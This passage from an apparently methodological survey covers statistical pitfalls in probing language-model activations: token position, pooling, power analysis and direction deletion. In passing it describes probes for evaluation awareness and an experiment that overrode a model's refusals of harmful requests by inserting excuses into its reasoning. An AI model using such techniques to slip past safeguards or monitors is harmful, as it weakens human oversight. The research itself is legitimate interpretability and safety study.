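Dropping "Answer" had a much larger effect. With only the question in front, the directions were again close to those for bare statements. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence, while keeping "Answer:" at the end, also shifted them, though by less. The cue to answer therefore seems to matter more than the punctuation mark.

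### The answer about to be written

A cue to answer matters because of what the model does next. At the last layer, it normalises the final token's vector and multiplies the result, $\tilde h$, by the unembedding matrix. If $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ are the rows for two possible answers, then in most models

$$\log\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})\cdot \tilde h$$

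The right-hand side is a linear probe, so the model's upcoming answer is linearly readable at the last layer, and usually for some layers before it. If a model answers "yes" to 95% of true statements and "no" to 95% of false ones, a probe that reads only that answer will classify truth with 95% accuracy.

Reversing some of the questions separates the two. Suppose that a share $c$ of the prompts ask whether the statement is correct, that the rest ask whether it is incorrect, and that the model answers both kinds correctly with probability $a$. A probe that takes "yes" to mean "true" then has an accuracy of

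$$c\,a + (1-c)(1-a)$$

With $c = 1$, this is $a$. With $c = 1/2$, it is 50% however good the model is, so a probe that still does well must be reading something else. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* never reversed its questions in this way. It found that differently worded questions gave closely aligned directions. The model may represent truth in the same way for each wording, but the probes could instead be detecting an affirmative answer each time.

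Han and colleagues measured how closely a probe's success can follow the writing of the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved puzzles with several candidate answers and reasoned in writing first. The probe was slightly more complex than an ordinary linear one, because it compared the activation with an embedding of each candidate. Guessing gives about 18%:

| Where the probe read | Accuracy on the final answer, % |
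|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 17.8 |
| Halfway through the reasoning | 18.1 |
| 16 tokens before the conclusion first names the answer | 18.2 |
| 4 tokens before | 39.3 |
| 1 token before | 85.7 |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9 |

Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe could read that name far better than the final answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same result, with 87% for the next name and 24% for the final answer. In Qwen, the gap was nearly as large at layer 20 of 32 (91% against 21%), so the gap isn't limited to the last layer, where the next word has to be readable. At random other positions in the same texts, the probe read the next name no better than chance.

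A low score for the final answer could also mean that the probe was not sensitive enough. Han and colleagues tested this by adding the right candidate's embedding to the activations and refitting the probe. Adding the embedding at full strength raised the probe's accuracy on Qwen from 22% to 98%, and adding it at a tenth of that strength raised accuracy to 32%. The probe can evidently detect a fairly weak signal of that form, but the model may store its answer in another form.

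The word a model is about to write doesn't always explain why a probe can read the answer. Han and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, using a probe that pools all the earlier tokens with learned weights. Before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter, the probe predicted the final answer 40 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common letter. An attempt to find out why this result differed from that of the puzzle experiment failed because some probes didn't train properly.

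Another way to separate the model's answer from the truth is to test the probe on questions the model got wrong. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the same probe picked the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time. This is expected, because Han and colleagues trained it on the model's answers. But a probe trained on correct answers could learn the same signal if the model is usually right, and only its scores on the model's mistakes would show that it had.

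A probe can also read information that won't appear in the model's answer. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, gave Qwen3.5 models logic problems with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". They trained linear probes at the answer slot, the position just after the tag that opens the answer. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring label at that position was correct 33.3% of the time, the same as always giving one answer would score on balanced labels. The probe was correct 91.8% of the time, so it can't just have been reading that label.

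### A variable missing from the final token

If a probe fails at the final prompt token, the variable may still be readable elsewhere. Anything in the prompt that affects the first token of the answer has to reach the final prompt token in some form, but perhaps only after the model has combined it with other information. A variable can affect the rest of the answer without ever being stored at the final prompt token, because the answer's tokens can attend directly to any token in the prompt.

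Yan and colleagues compared the answer slot with the end of the original prompt, before the answer tag. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Model | Familiar vocabulary, end of prompt | Familiar vocabulary, answer slot | New vocabulary, end of prompt | New vocabulary, answer slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90.8 | 91.8 | 51.6 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95.1 | 96.2 | 64.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5 | 97.2 | 61.1 | 83.0 |

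On problems like the training ones, probes at the end of the prompt and at the answer slot scored within about a point of each other. On problems with new vocabulary, probes at the answer slot scored 13 to 22 points higher. Perhaps the models complete some of the reasoning only at the answer slot, and the probes at the end of the prompt relied more on particular words. Comparing the positions only on familiar vocabulary would have given no reason to prefer either.

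In one model, reading at the last token worked only in the earliest layers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tested its direction on 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 real chats. All six models had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7. For Nemotron, the largest at 49 billion parameters, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to 0.5 (chance) in the rest. The other models separated the prompts in deeper layers.

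Averaging Nemotron's scores over all the tokens of each prompt changed the AUROC to about 0.3 from the middle layers onwards. With 100 prompts of each kind, this is about five standard deviations below 0.5, so sampling error can't explain it. But the ranking is backwards, because the probe's orientation was set on two other benchmarks and was wrong for MASK. Pooling therefore revealed a difference between the two sets of prompts, but this is doubtful evidence of evaluation awareness, because a direction that represents "this is a test" shouldn't reverse between benchmarks. The study's random-direction control doesn't resolve this doubt, because it used the last token and not the average.

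### What pooling gains and loses

Whether an average helps depends on how widely the signal is spread. Suppose that the variable shifts the activation by $s$ at $k$ of the $T$ tokens, and that each token also has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shift in the average is $ks/T$ and the noise is $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{T}} \cdot \frac{s}{\sigma}$$

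Reading one token that carries the signal gives $s/\sigma$. In a prompt of 100 tokens, pooling is therefore ten times worse if only one token carries the signal, equally good if ten do, and ten times better if all of them do. The real gains are smaller because tokens in the same prompt share a topic and style, so their noise isn't independent.

Averaging over tokens also gives the probe more correlates to use. At the embedding layer, the average is a weighted count of the words in the prompt, without their order. So a probe on the average can use differences in vocabulary even before the first layer processes the prompt, while a probe on a fixed final token can't.

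Prompt length can also affect the average through the first token, which in many models has an enormous vector $v$ that is nearly the same for every prompt. The average over $T$ tokens contains $v/T$, which is twice as large for a prompt of 50 tokens as for one of 100. Leaving out the first token removes this term, and Han and colleagues did so in their main pooled probe. The average for Nemotron included every token, and its benchmark prompts and chats differed in length, so length could account for some of the reversed ranking.

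### Few dimensions at the end of the prompt

A fixed final token avoids these problems, but activations vary along few directions there. In Reblitz-Richardson's four models, the participation ratio at the last template token before the answer was 8.6 to 14.7. Two unrelated directions would therefore typically have a cosine of about 0.26 to 0.34 there, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 at the end of the request, so a high cosine between two probe directions is weaker evidence of a connection at the template token.

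A token with a low effective dimension can still contain a lot of information, because the participation ratio depends on variance and a probe can read a variable from a direction with hardly any variance. Some of the difference between the two tokens is probably there because the template token is the same in every prompt, while the last word of the request varies.

The choice of layer can mislead a comparison in a similar way. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between requests with and without harmful content, and calculated a score that is positive when adding the harmful content affected refusal more than removing it did. At layer 16, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.82 and OLMo-3-7B scored −0.20, a difference of 1.03 before rounding, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.61. The difference suggested that Llama's refusals, once triggered, were unusually hard to reverse.

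But removing harmful content had a consistent effect in Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14, and not at layer 16. By layer 16, Llama's response was apparently already determined, while OLMo's wasn't. At layer 12, before either model's response was determined, the scores were −0.28 and −0.54, a difference of only 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for that difference, so it may be zero. This experiment intervened at different layers rather than comparing probes at different tokens, but probes have the same problem if one model's response is already determined at the chosen location and the other's isn't.

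### Choosing the position that scores best

Searching over positions as well as layers raises the chance level further. With 30 layers and 20 positions, there are 600 scores. Suppose each class has 100 items and the scores are independent. The best AUROC on pure noise would then have a median of about 0.62 and exceed 0.65 one time in 20. As with layers, the permutation null has to repeat the whole search.

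Researchers can also choose a position indirectly, through the wording of the prompt. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, asked four language models to rate the concreteness of a noun, and trained a small neural network on the last token's activation to predict people's ratings. Its predictions correlated with those ratings at about 0.98 when the noun was the last word of the prompt, and at about 0.80 ± 0.10 when other words followed it. Ghosh and Jiang then used the prompt with the highest correlation for their experiments.

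Position may not be the only reason for the gap. Prompts that gave a whole sentence first and still ended with the noun reached only 0.82 to 0.92. Memorising noun ratings may also have helped. The 25,000 sentences contain 15,853 distinct nouns, so more than a third of the sentences share their noun with another sentence. Unless all sentences with the same noun are in the same fold, the network can learn the ratings of some test nouns during training.

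With this much data, picking the best prompt probably didn't improve the results much by luck. The more serious problem is that people had rated the nouns in isolation, but Ghosh and Jiang wanted to study how concrete a noun is in its sentence. In "window of opportunity", a good measure should give "window" a low score even though its rating is high. Choosing the prompt that best predicts the ratings favours prompts that help the probe identify the word rather than its meaning in context.

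### A protocol

These problems call for decisions before the researcher trains the final probe:

1. End every prompt with the same neutral suffix, such as the fixed tokens of the chat template, and match the last token before it between the classes. A cue such as "Answer:" is fixed but not neutral. If the result changes with a second suffix, report both.
2. Counterbalance the answer labels against the variable. For yes-or-no questions, reverse half of them. For multiple choice, randomise which letter goes with which option. Then report the probe's accuracy separately for each version and for the model's mistakes.
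3. Sweep over positions, and define them by their role, because prompts differ in length. Useful candidates are the last token of the word in question, the last token of the request, each template token, and the average over the request.
4. Choose the position inside cross-validation. With five folds, set one aside and use only the other four to choose the position, the layer and the penalty. Refit the probe on those four and score it once on the fold set aside, then repeat for the other folds. If the folds choose very different positions, the data don't support a claim that one position is special.
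5. Fit a position-only baseline, a classifier that gets only the token's index, its distance from the end and the length of the prompt. For probes inside written reasoning, add the random labels for positions that Mehrafarin and Konstas used.

The baseline should account for any regular order in the text. In another experiment, on questions with lettered options, Han and colleagues trained a probe to predict which option a reasoning model would mention next, and it scored 79%. With shuffled labels it still scored 43%, compared with 33% for guessing, because models tend to discuss the options in order. The probe beat this control by 36 points, but the control did not meet the criterion they had set in advance, so they withheld their conclusion for this model.

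### When the final token is the right choice

The final prompt token is the natural place to test a claim about what the model is about to do, such as whether it will refuse a request. For such a claim, the coming answer is the variable of interest rather than a confound. The final prompt token also suits a monitor that has to act before the model writes anything. The monitor can read a single vector that can depend on the whole prompt, so it needs hardly any more compute for a long prompt than for a short one.

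For other claims, the researcher needs a separate reason to read at the final token. Marks and Tegmark read at the closing punctuation mark of their statements because swapping activations there had changed the model's answers. Someone studying the meaning of one word should include that word's last token. In "The window of opportunity closed", the words that reveal the meaning of "window" come after it, so a later token is needed too. A probe that scores exactly at chance on the final token isn't enough to show that the model doesn't represent a variable.

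## Could the study have detected the effect?

A probe may score at chance because it reads at the wrong token, or because the researcher had too little data to detect an effect. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. Researchers take a probe that finds nothing as evidence that the model doesn't represent a variable, and an intervention with no measured effect as evidence that the model doesn't use it. Neither result is much evidence if the study would probably have missed a real effect.

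### How many test items a probe needs

Suppose that a probe for a two-way label has a true accuracy of 55%, and that a researcher wants to distinguish it from guessing. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed accuracy has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For the probe to pass that line four times in five, its true accuracy has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. Solving for the number of independent test items gives

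$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

Detecting a true accuracy of 60% takes about 190 test items, and detecting 52% takes about 4,900. Leung's sentiment experiment used 48 test prompts, so a probe's true accuracy would have to be about 70% to be detected.

For most other measures, the minimum detectable effect is roughly 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives general formulas for language model evaluations, and they also apply to interventions. If the outcome of an intervention is a sampled answer, some of the noise comes from the sampling, and researchers can reduce it by sampling more answers to each prompt, without writing new prompts. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from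 13.2 percentage points to 7.5.

Testing more hypotheses increases the sample a study needs. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so a researcher who applies it to 30 layers needs about 1,600 items to detect 55% accuracy at a given layer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases that language models don't mention, typically tested 30 to 190 concepts per model. By the same calculation, correcting for that many tests multiplies the required sample by about 2.0 to 2.6 compared with a single test. The study used 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs in its final stage and reported what effects it could detect with samples of different sizes.

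### Comparing two probes on the same items

When a researcher compares two probes on the same test items, the items that both get right or both get wrong don't help to show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the disagreements. If the first probe alone is right on $b$ items and the second alone on $c$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here $b$ and $c$ must be counts. Some papers print the formula with proportions, but then the result can't exceed 1, so no difference would be significant.

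Suppose that one probe alone is right on 8% of items and the other alone on 5%. They disagree on 13% of items and differ in accuracy by 3 points. The required number of items is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.13} + 0.84\sqrt{0.13 - 0.03^2}}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}130$$

With that many items, the researcher would expect about 90 disagreements in favour of one probe and 57 in favour of the other, which gives a $\chi^2$ of about 7.4. Pairing greatly reduces the number of test items needed. If the accuracies were 88% and 85% and each probe had its own test set, each set would need about 2,000 items. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, has a quick formula for two separate proportions and a simulation for cases where the same items tend to be hard for both models.

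*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends simulation more generally. The researcher assumes a true effect, generates thousands of artificial datasets, and runs the planned test on each. The power is the share of tests that give a significant result in the right direction. In an example comparing two language systems, 6% of items are answered correctly only by the first and 4% only by the second. With 500 items, the power is about 25%, and with 2,000 it is nearly 80%.

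Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. With 500 items, only an unusually large observed gap is significant, so the significant gaps in this example are on average 1.9 times the true gap, compared with 1.1 times with 2,000 items. If a small probing study reports a significant advantage for one layer, the true advantage is probably smaller.

### Planning the size of a probing dataset

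Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, were the first to propose a way of estimating how much data a comparison of probes needs. Their method starts with a pilot study, in which two probes have accuracies $R_1$ and $R_2$. If larger samples change each accuracy by less than half the gap between them, the ranking can't reverse. Zhu and colleagues therefore put half the gap into a generalization bound, a theorem that limits how far a trained classifier is likely to fall short of the best classifier of its kind. Solving for the number of training items gives

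$$n_{\text{train}} = \frac{8\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{(R_1-R_2)^2}$$

Here $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of classifiers the probe could become, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, which they set to $10^{-8}$.

To check the recommendations, they estimated power in the way that Card and colleagues suggest. They repeatedly sampled test items, applied McNemar's test, and counted the significant results over several training runs. They used one test item for every four training items. These are three of their comparisons:

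| Comparison | Gap in pilots, points | Recommended training items | Training items that gave 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a damaged copy, detecting swapped words | 8.8 to 14.9 | 17,331 to 49,647 | 1,024 |
| BERT and GloVe, detecting tense | 0.9 to 4.9 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 | 16,384 |
| Linear probe and probe with a hidden layer, detecting swapped words | 0.7 to 2.2 | 801,472 to 7,757,460 | Not reached at 65,536 |

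In the first two comparisons, the recommended sizes were large enough, but they were about 10 to 280 times the smallest sizes that worked. They also depended heavily on chance in the pilot. The gap between BERT and GloVe ranged from 0.9 to 4.9 points across pilots, and because the formula squares the gap, the recommended size varied 29-fold.

The bound doesn't guarantee that even these sizes are enough, because Zhu and colleagues undercounted the classifiers. A linear probe on $D$ dimensions has $D+1$ adjustable numbers, each with $2^{32}$ possible values in their setup. They counted $2^{32}(D+1)$ classifiers, but there are $(2^{32})^{D+1}$. With the correct count, the smallest recommendation in the table would rise from 17,331 to more than six million. The recommendations are therefore a rule of thumb, and the simulation of power is the more useful part of the method.

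Zhu and colleagues said that the third comparison "collapses", meaning that there was no real difference, but a non-significant result can't show that. If the two probes disagreed on 30% of items, a test set of 16,384 items could reliably detect a gap of about 1.2 points but would probably miss a gap of half a point.

### Items that share a template

All these numbers assume independent items, but probing datasets often contain many statements from each template. If a probe tends to be right on some templates and wrong on others, a second statement from the same template adds less information than one from a new template. When every template has $m$ items and any two items from the same template have a correlation of $\rho$, Miller's formula for clustered standard errors simplifies to an effective sample size of

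$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 800 items from 20 templates, $m$ is 40. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the effective sample is $800/8.8$, or about 91 items. The lowest accuracy the study could detect then rises from about 55% to about 65%.

Writing more statements from the same templates would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of templates divided by $\rho$, which is 100 here. Similarly, with Noël's framings, more items couldn't make up for using only one framing. The researcher needs more templates, and should resample whole templates when estimating uncertainty.

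Miller found large effects of this kind in real evaluations. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For answers from an Anthropic model, allowing for shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones.

### Limits of very small designs

In a permutation test with $B$ random permutations, the real labelling counts as one more possible arrangement, so the usual $p$-value is

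$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of permuted scores at least as high as the real one}}{B+1}$$

The $p$-value from a test with $B$ permutations can't be lower than $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.05 for 19 permutations and 0.001 for 999. A researcher who tests 600 combinations of layer and position at the 0.05 level with a Bonferroni correction needs at least 11,999 permutations before any combination can pass. A null distribution made from the best score across all combinations in each permutation avoids this requirement. The same limit applies when a direction is compared with random directions. Reblitz-Richardson used 20 random directions in one steering experiment, so even a direction that beat all of them would have had a $p$-value of 1/21, or 0.048.

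More computation doesn't always lower the smallest possible $p$-value. If every statement from a template has the same label, the researcher has to permute labels between templates. With three templates for each of two labels, there are only 20 arrangements, so no one-sided $p$-value can be below 0.05. McNemar's test has a similar limit when two probes rarely disagree. If they disagree on five items and the same probe is right on all five, the exact two-sided $p$-value is still 0.0625.

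Results with no events at all are easy to overinterpret. In Reblitz-Richardson's first attempt to make GPT-OSS-20B comply with harmful requests by putting excuses into its reasoning, none of 7 refusals changed. If the true rate of change is $r$, the probability of seeing none is $(1-r)^7$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the exact one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/7} \approx 0.35$$

The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives 43%, but it is accurate only for larger samples. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data, would show no uncertainty. Every resample of seven failures contains seven failures, so the interval runs from zero to zero.

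When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the later experiment with increasingly strong excuses, the strongest changed 5 of 10 refusals, close to the original 6. The earlier zero is unlikely to be luck, since a true rate of 50% would produce no changes in 7 trials less than 1% of the time. The first excuses may have been too weak.

### How to support a claim of no effect

A researcher who wants to claim that a probe is no better than guessing needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. The researcher then tests two hypotheses, that the probe beats guessing by at least the margin and that it does worse than guessing by at least the margin. Rejecting both at the 5% level supports the claim that any effect is smaller than the margin. In practice, the researcher checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies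 entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

Suppose a probe scores 51% on 800 independent items and the margin is 5 points. The 90% interval runs from about 48% to 54%, which is within 5 points of 50%, so the probe passes. If the items come from the 20 templates described above, the interval runs from about 42% to 60%, and the same score doesn't support the claim. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true accuracy is exactly 50%, a study needs about 860 independent items, slightly more than it needs to detect an accuracy of 55%. Choosing the margin is the hard part, because five points of accuracy might be useless to a monitor but still matter for a theory of how the model works.

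*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of drift in language models' stored memories, shows how to report a null result when the data can't show that two conditions are equivalent. One change to the method made a difference of 0.009 on the study's drift measure, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.033. The minimum detectable effect was about 0.033, so the study reported the result as inconclusive. It estimated that detecting an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many items. This estimate is less certain because the observed 0.009 could be noise.

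Card and colleagues advise against calculating a finished study's power from the effect it observed. An observed effect exactly at the 5% significance threshold always gives a calculated power of about 50%, whatever the sample size, so the calculation gives no information beyond the $p$-value. A minimum detectable effect based on the standard error doesn't have this problem.

### When only one of two effects is significant

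Suppose a researcher tests a probe on two models, with 400 independent items for each. The probe scores 56% on the first model and 53% on the second. The first score is significantly above chance and the second isn't, but to conclude that the models differ, the researcher has to test the difference between the scores. That difference is 3 points with a standard error of 3.5, so there is no good evidence that the models differ.

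Reblitz-Richardson made this mistake in an early analysis. In 11 matched pairs of requests, copying activations only within the moral subspace had an effect above its minimum detectable effect, while a comparison intervention didn't. Reblitz-Richardson concluded from this that the model's refusals depended on features outside that subspace. With 23 pairs and a direct comparison of effect sizes, the data supported a weaker conclusion, that copying within the moral subspace carried over only part of the effect of copying the full activation. It changed the refusal measure by 0.028, compared with 0.083 for the full activation.

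The minimum detectable effect is also the wrong threshold for judging an observed result. An observed effect of 2.3 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, even though the study would have less than 80% power to detect a true effect of that size.

### When more data can't help

In Reblitz-Richardson's work, a power calculation also prevented a pointless experiment. Copying activations from a matched request sometimes raised and sometimes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's refusal measure. The median change was only 0.029, with a standard deviation of 0.31. With that much variation, 23 pairs could detect an average change only if it was about 0.18 or larger, more than twice the effect found in OLMo. Running the same experiment on more requests seemed the obvious next step.

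Before rerunning the experiment, Reblitz-Richardson used the saved results to build a power table, which estimates how small an effect each sample size could detect. The main comparison was a ratio, the effect of a partial intervention divided by the effect of the full one. Llama already refused the harmful requests 83% to 100% of the time, so the full intervention had little room to increase refusal, and the ratio's denominator was close to zero. The ratio's 95% interval ran from −2.3 to 4.9, and according to the table, no feasible sample would narrow it enough. Reblitz-Richardson dropped the rerun and instead studied the reverse intervention, removing harmful content, because the model's refusals had room to change there.

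The same intervention did change Llama's moral judgements consistently, which showed that the copying worked. Without this positive control, a bug in the code could have explained the erratic results. In another experiment with 42 pairs, a preregistered power table predicted that a secondary comparison would remain unresolved, and it did, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39.

### An adequate sample with an inadequate probe

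*Before the Choice* tested whether a language model represents the consequences of an option it doesn't choose. Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small symbolic maze and answered A or B. A probe used the model's activation just before the answer to predict which of six candidate states came second on the path the model was about to reject. The mazes came in pairs that differed on the rejected path, and the probe had to be right on both mazes in a pair.

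The study fixed its probe and criteria in advance and used the test set once. It required at least 180 usable pairs from 100 families of mazes and got 293 pairs from 200 families. The probe was right on 2.0% of pairs, compared with 2.8% for independent guesses and 19.5% for a baseline that used features of the text and the model's A-or-B answer. The probe had to beat this baseline and three others, but beat only one of the four.

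The study preregistered the required counts without basing them on a power calculation. If we treat the pairs as independent, 293 are enough to distinguish a true rate of about 6% from guessing. Beating the text baseline would have required a true rate of roughly 26% to 30%. The 95% interval for the probe's score was 0.7% to 3.8%, so a larger test set would not have made the probe succeed.

The result could still have meant either that the activation didn't contain the information in a readable form or that the probe couldn't read it. Follow-up tests supported the second explanation. The probe, which represented each candidate by the model's input embeddings for its arbitrary label, couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt named explicitly. Ordinary linear probes read other variables from the same model, including its choice, with 97% to 100% accuracy. A power calculation couldn't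 have revealed this problem, because it is based on the assumption that the probe can detect an effect of the given size.

The study then redesigned the task and required the probe to pass positive controls before interpreting its result. The probe had to identify which of two states on the rejected path led to a reward. For the main control, it had to identify the first state on the chosen path from 12 candidates with at least 80% accuracy. In the first run, it scored 39.9% on the control and 47.9% on the rejected path, where guessing gives 50%. The study called the rejected-path result inconclusive, since a probe that failed the easier task might well have missed information that was harder to read.

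More training data greatly improved accuracy on the control, which rose from 39% with about 218 training mazes to 75% with 852, after the study had also switched to a better layer. The final version used separate mazes to choose the layer by its performance on the control, and reached 88.6%. It also identified the continuation of the chosen path with 75.6% accuracy and that of the rejected path with 52.1% ($p = 0.18$).

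This null result is much more informative than the first because the probe could read similar information about the chosen path. But its 95% interval runs from 48.0% to 55.7%, so a small effect is still possible. A proposed new test with about 600 families of mazes was dropped because it would have had only about 35% power if the true accuracy was 52%. By the same calculation, 80% power would require roughly 1,900 families.

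Passing a positive control shows that the probe can detect the control variable, which may be much easier to read than the variable being studied. Han and colleagues' test, which adds a signal to the activations, comes closer to measuring a detection limit. Such a test shows how strong a signal of that form must be for the probe to find it. Researchers can also use it to decide how many test items they need to detect the weakest signal that matters.

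## Does deleting or changing what a probe reads show that the model uses it?

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a variable by deleting the probe's direction from the activations, or pushing the activations along it, and checking whether the output changes. But a probe's weights only describe how to predict the variable and don't necessarily point along the direction in which the network stores it, so deleting the probe's direction can leave the variable in place.

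### What the weights cancel

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues explained this problem for classifiers trained on brain recordings. Suppose that two sensors record

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

where $s$ is the signal and $n$ is noise that reaches both sensors. The best linear probe is $x_1 - x_2$, which returns $s$ exactly. It gives both sensors equally large weights, although $x_2$ contains no signal, because subtracting $x_2$ cancels the noise. The earlier example of truth and an unrelated feature has the same form.

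Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the recordings shows where the signal is. If $s$ and $n$ are independent, with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$, then

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2 & \sigma_n^2\\ \sigma_n^2 & \sigma_n^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

which points along $x_1$ alone. For a two-way label, the same multiplication turns the weights of a least-squares probe into the difference of means. This may be why the difference of means worked so much better than logistic regression when Marks and Tegmark intervened on their smaller model.

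To delete a probe's direction, a researcher replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. In the example, this turns $(s+n,\ n)$ into $(n+s/2,\ n+s/2)$. The deletion has moved half of the signal into a coordinate that had none.

*Pretty Linear Liars* describes a related problem with regression probes, which can put most of their weight on directions along which the activations barely vary. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight is

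$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_i}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}_i$ is the component's covariance with the target, $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of prompts and $\lambda$ is the penalty on large weights. A component unrelated to the target still has some covariance with it by chance, typically $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$ when the target has a standard deviation of 1. Without a penalty, the typical weight is therefore $1/(\sigma_i\sqrt{n})$, which grows as the component's variance shrinks. With 8,000 prompts, a component with a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with a standard deviation of 0.001 gets about 11. A penalty of $\lambda = 10^4$ cuts the larger weight to less than 0.00001.

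Testing on held-out data doesn't always reveal the problem. It did for birth years in Llama-2-7B, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on new people, while the penalised probe's error barely changed. But in a toy transformer, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times more accurately than the penalised one, even though steering with it had virtually no effect. When the researchers fitted that probe to every possible input, a single component held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. That component's variance was about $10^{-18}$, which is probably rounding error.

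The size of the edits explains part of the difference between the probes. In the Llama experiment, the researchers replaced the value along the probe's direction in one person's activation with the value from another's. The standard deviation of the activations is about 13 times smaller along the unpenalised direction than along the penalised one, so the swap moved the activation about 13 times less. A larger edit might have changed the output, but it would also have produced activations that the model never has in normal use.

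The paper recommends choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions, because choosing it by prediction error alone gives too small a penalty. In Llama, the best penalised direction was 26° from a direction trained to change the output, and the unpenalised one was 85° from it. Increasing the penalty further made the intervention worse. The theory covers only regression probes, so we don't know how far it applies to the logistic probes that most studies use.

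### Deleting until no probe works

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, deals with leftover information by deleting many directions:

1. Fit a linear probe for the variable.
2. Project its direction out of the activations.
3. Fit a new probe to the edited activations, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance.
4. Run the model with all these directions deleted and measure how much worse it does at its own task.
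5. Delete the same number of random directions and compare.

The loop in the first three steps is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues developed a year earlier to remove attributes such as gender from representations. Elazar and colleagues applied the full method to BERT and found that a probe's accuracy on a property didn't predict how much deleting that property hurt the model's word predictions. This was early evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read from it. BERT is far smaller than current language models, but researchers still use the method.

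INLP often deletes more than the variable. In the two-sensor example, it first deletes the direction $(1,-1)$. The probe can still partly read $s$ from what is left, so INLP deletes $(1,1)$ as well, and nothing remains. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues published LEACE, which erases a variable in one step and disturbs the activations as little as possible. For two classes whose averages differ by $\delta$, it computes

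$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average. The weights $w$ measure the variable, and the formula subtracts it along $\delta$, the direction in which it enters the activation. Afterwards the two classes have the same average, which guarantees that no linear probe can reach a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess. Applied to the example, the methods give:

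| Deletion | Activation afterwards | Can a new linear probe read $s$? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's direction | $(n+s/2,\ n+s/2)$ | Partly |
| Difference of means | $(0,\ n)$ | No |
| INLP | $(0,\ 0)$ | No |
| LEACE | $(n,\ n)$ | No |

Only LEACE removes $s$ and leaves $n$ intact in both coordinates.

Kumar and colleagues objected in 2022 that a probe also learns features that correlate with the variable, so erasing what the probe reads can remove features the model needs for other reasons. LEACE has the same problem because $\delta$, a difference of means, includes correlates such as length. Random deletions are a poor control because they don't target the correlate. A better check, which Elazar and colleagues also used, is to restore the variable itself. If performance recovers, the model was probably missing the variable and not just a correlate.

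*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studies cases where Llama-3.1-8B reasoned its way to a wrong answer on medical exam questions it usually got right. Liu computed a direction for these failures from a difference of means and deleted it at layer 16 to test whether it was a separate error signal. Accuracy on 1,273 questions fell by 3.6 points, while deleting ten random directions, one at a time, raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu says the evidence fits equally well whether the model needs the failure direction itself or the direction overlaps with computations the model needs.

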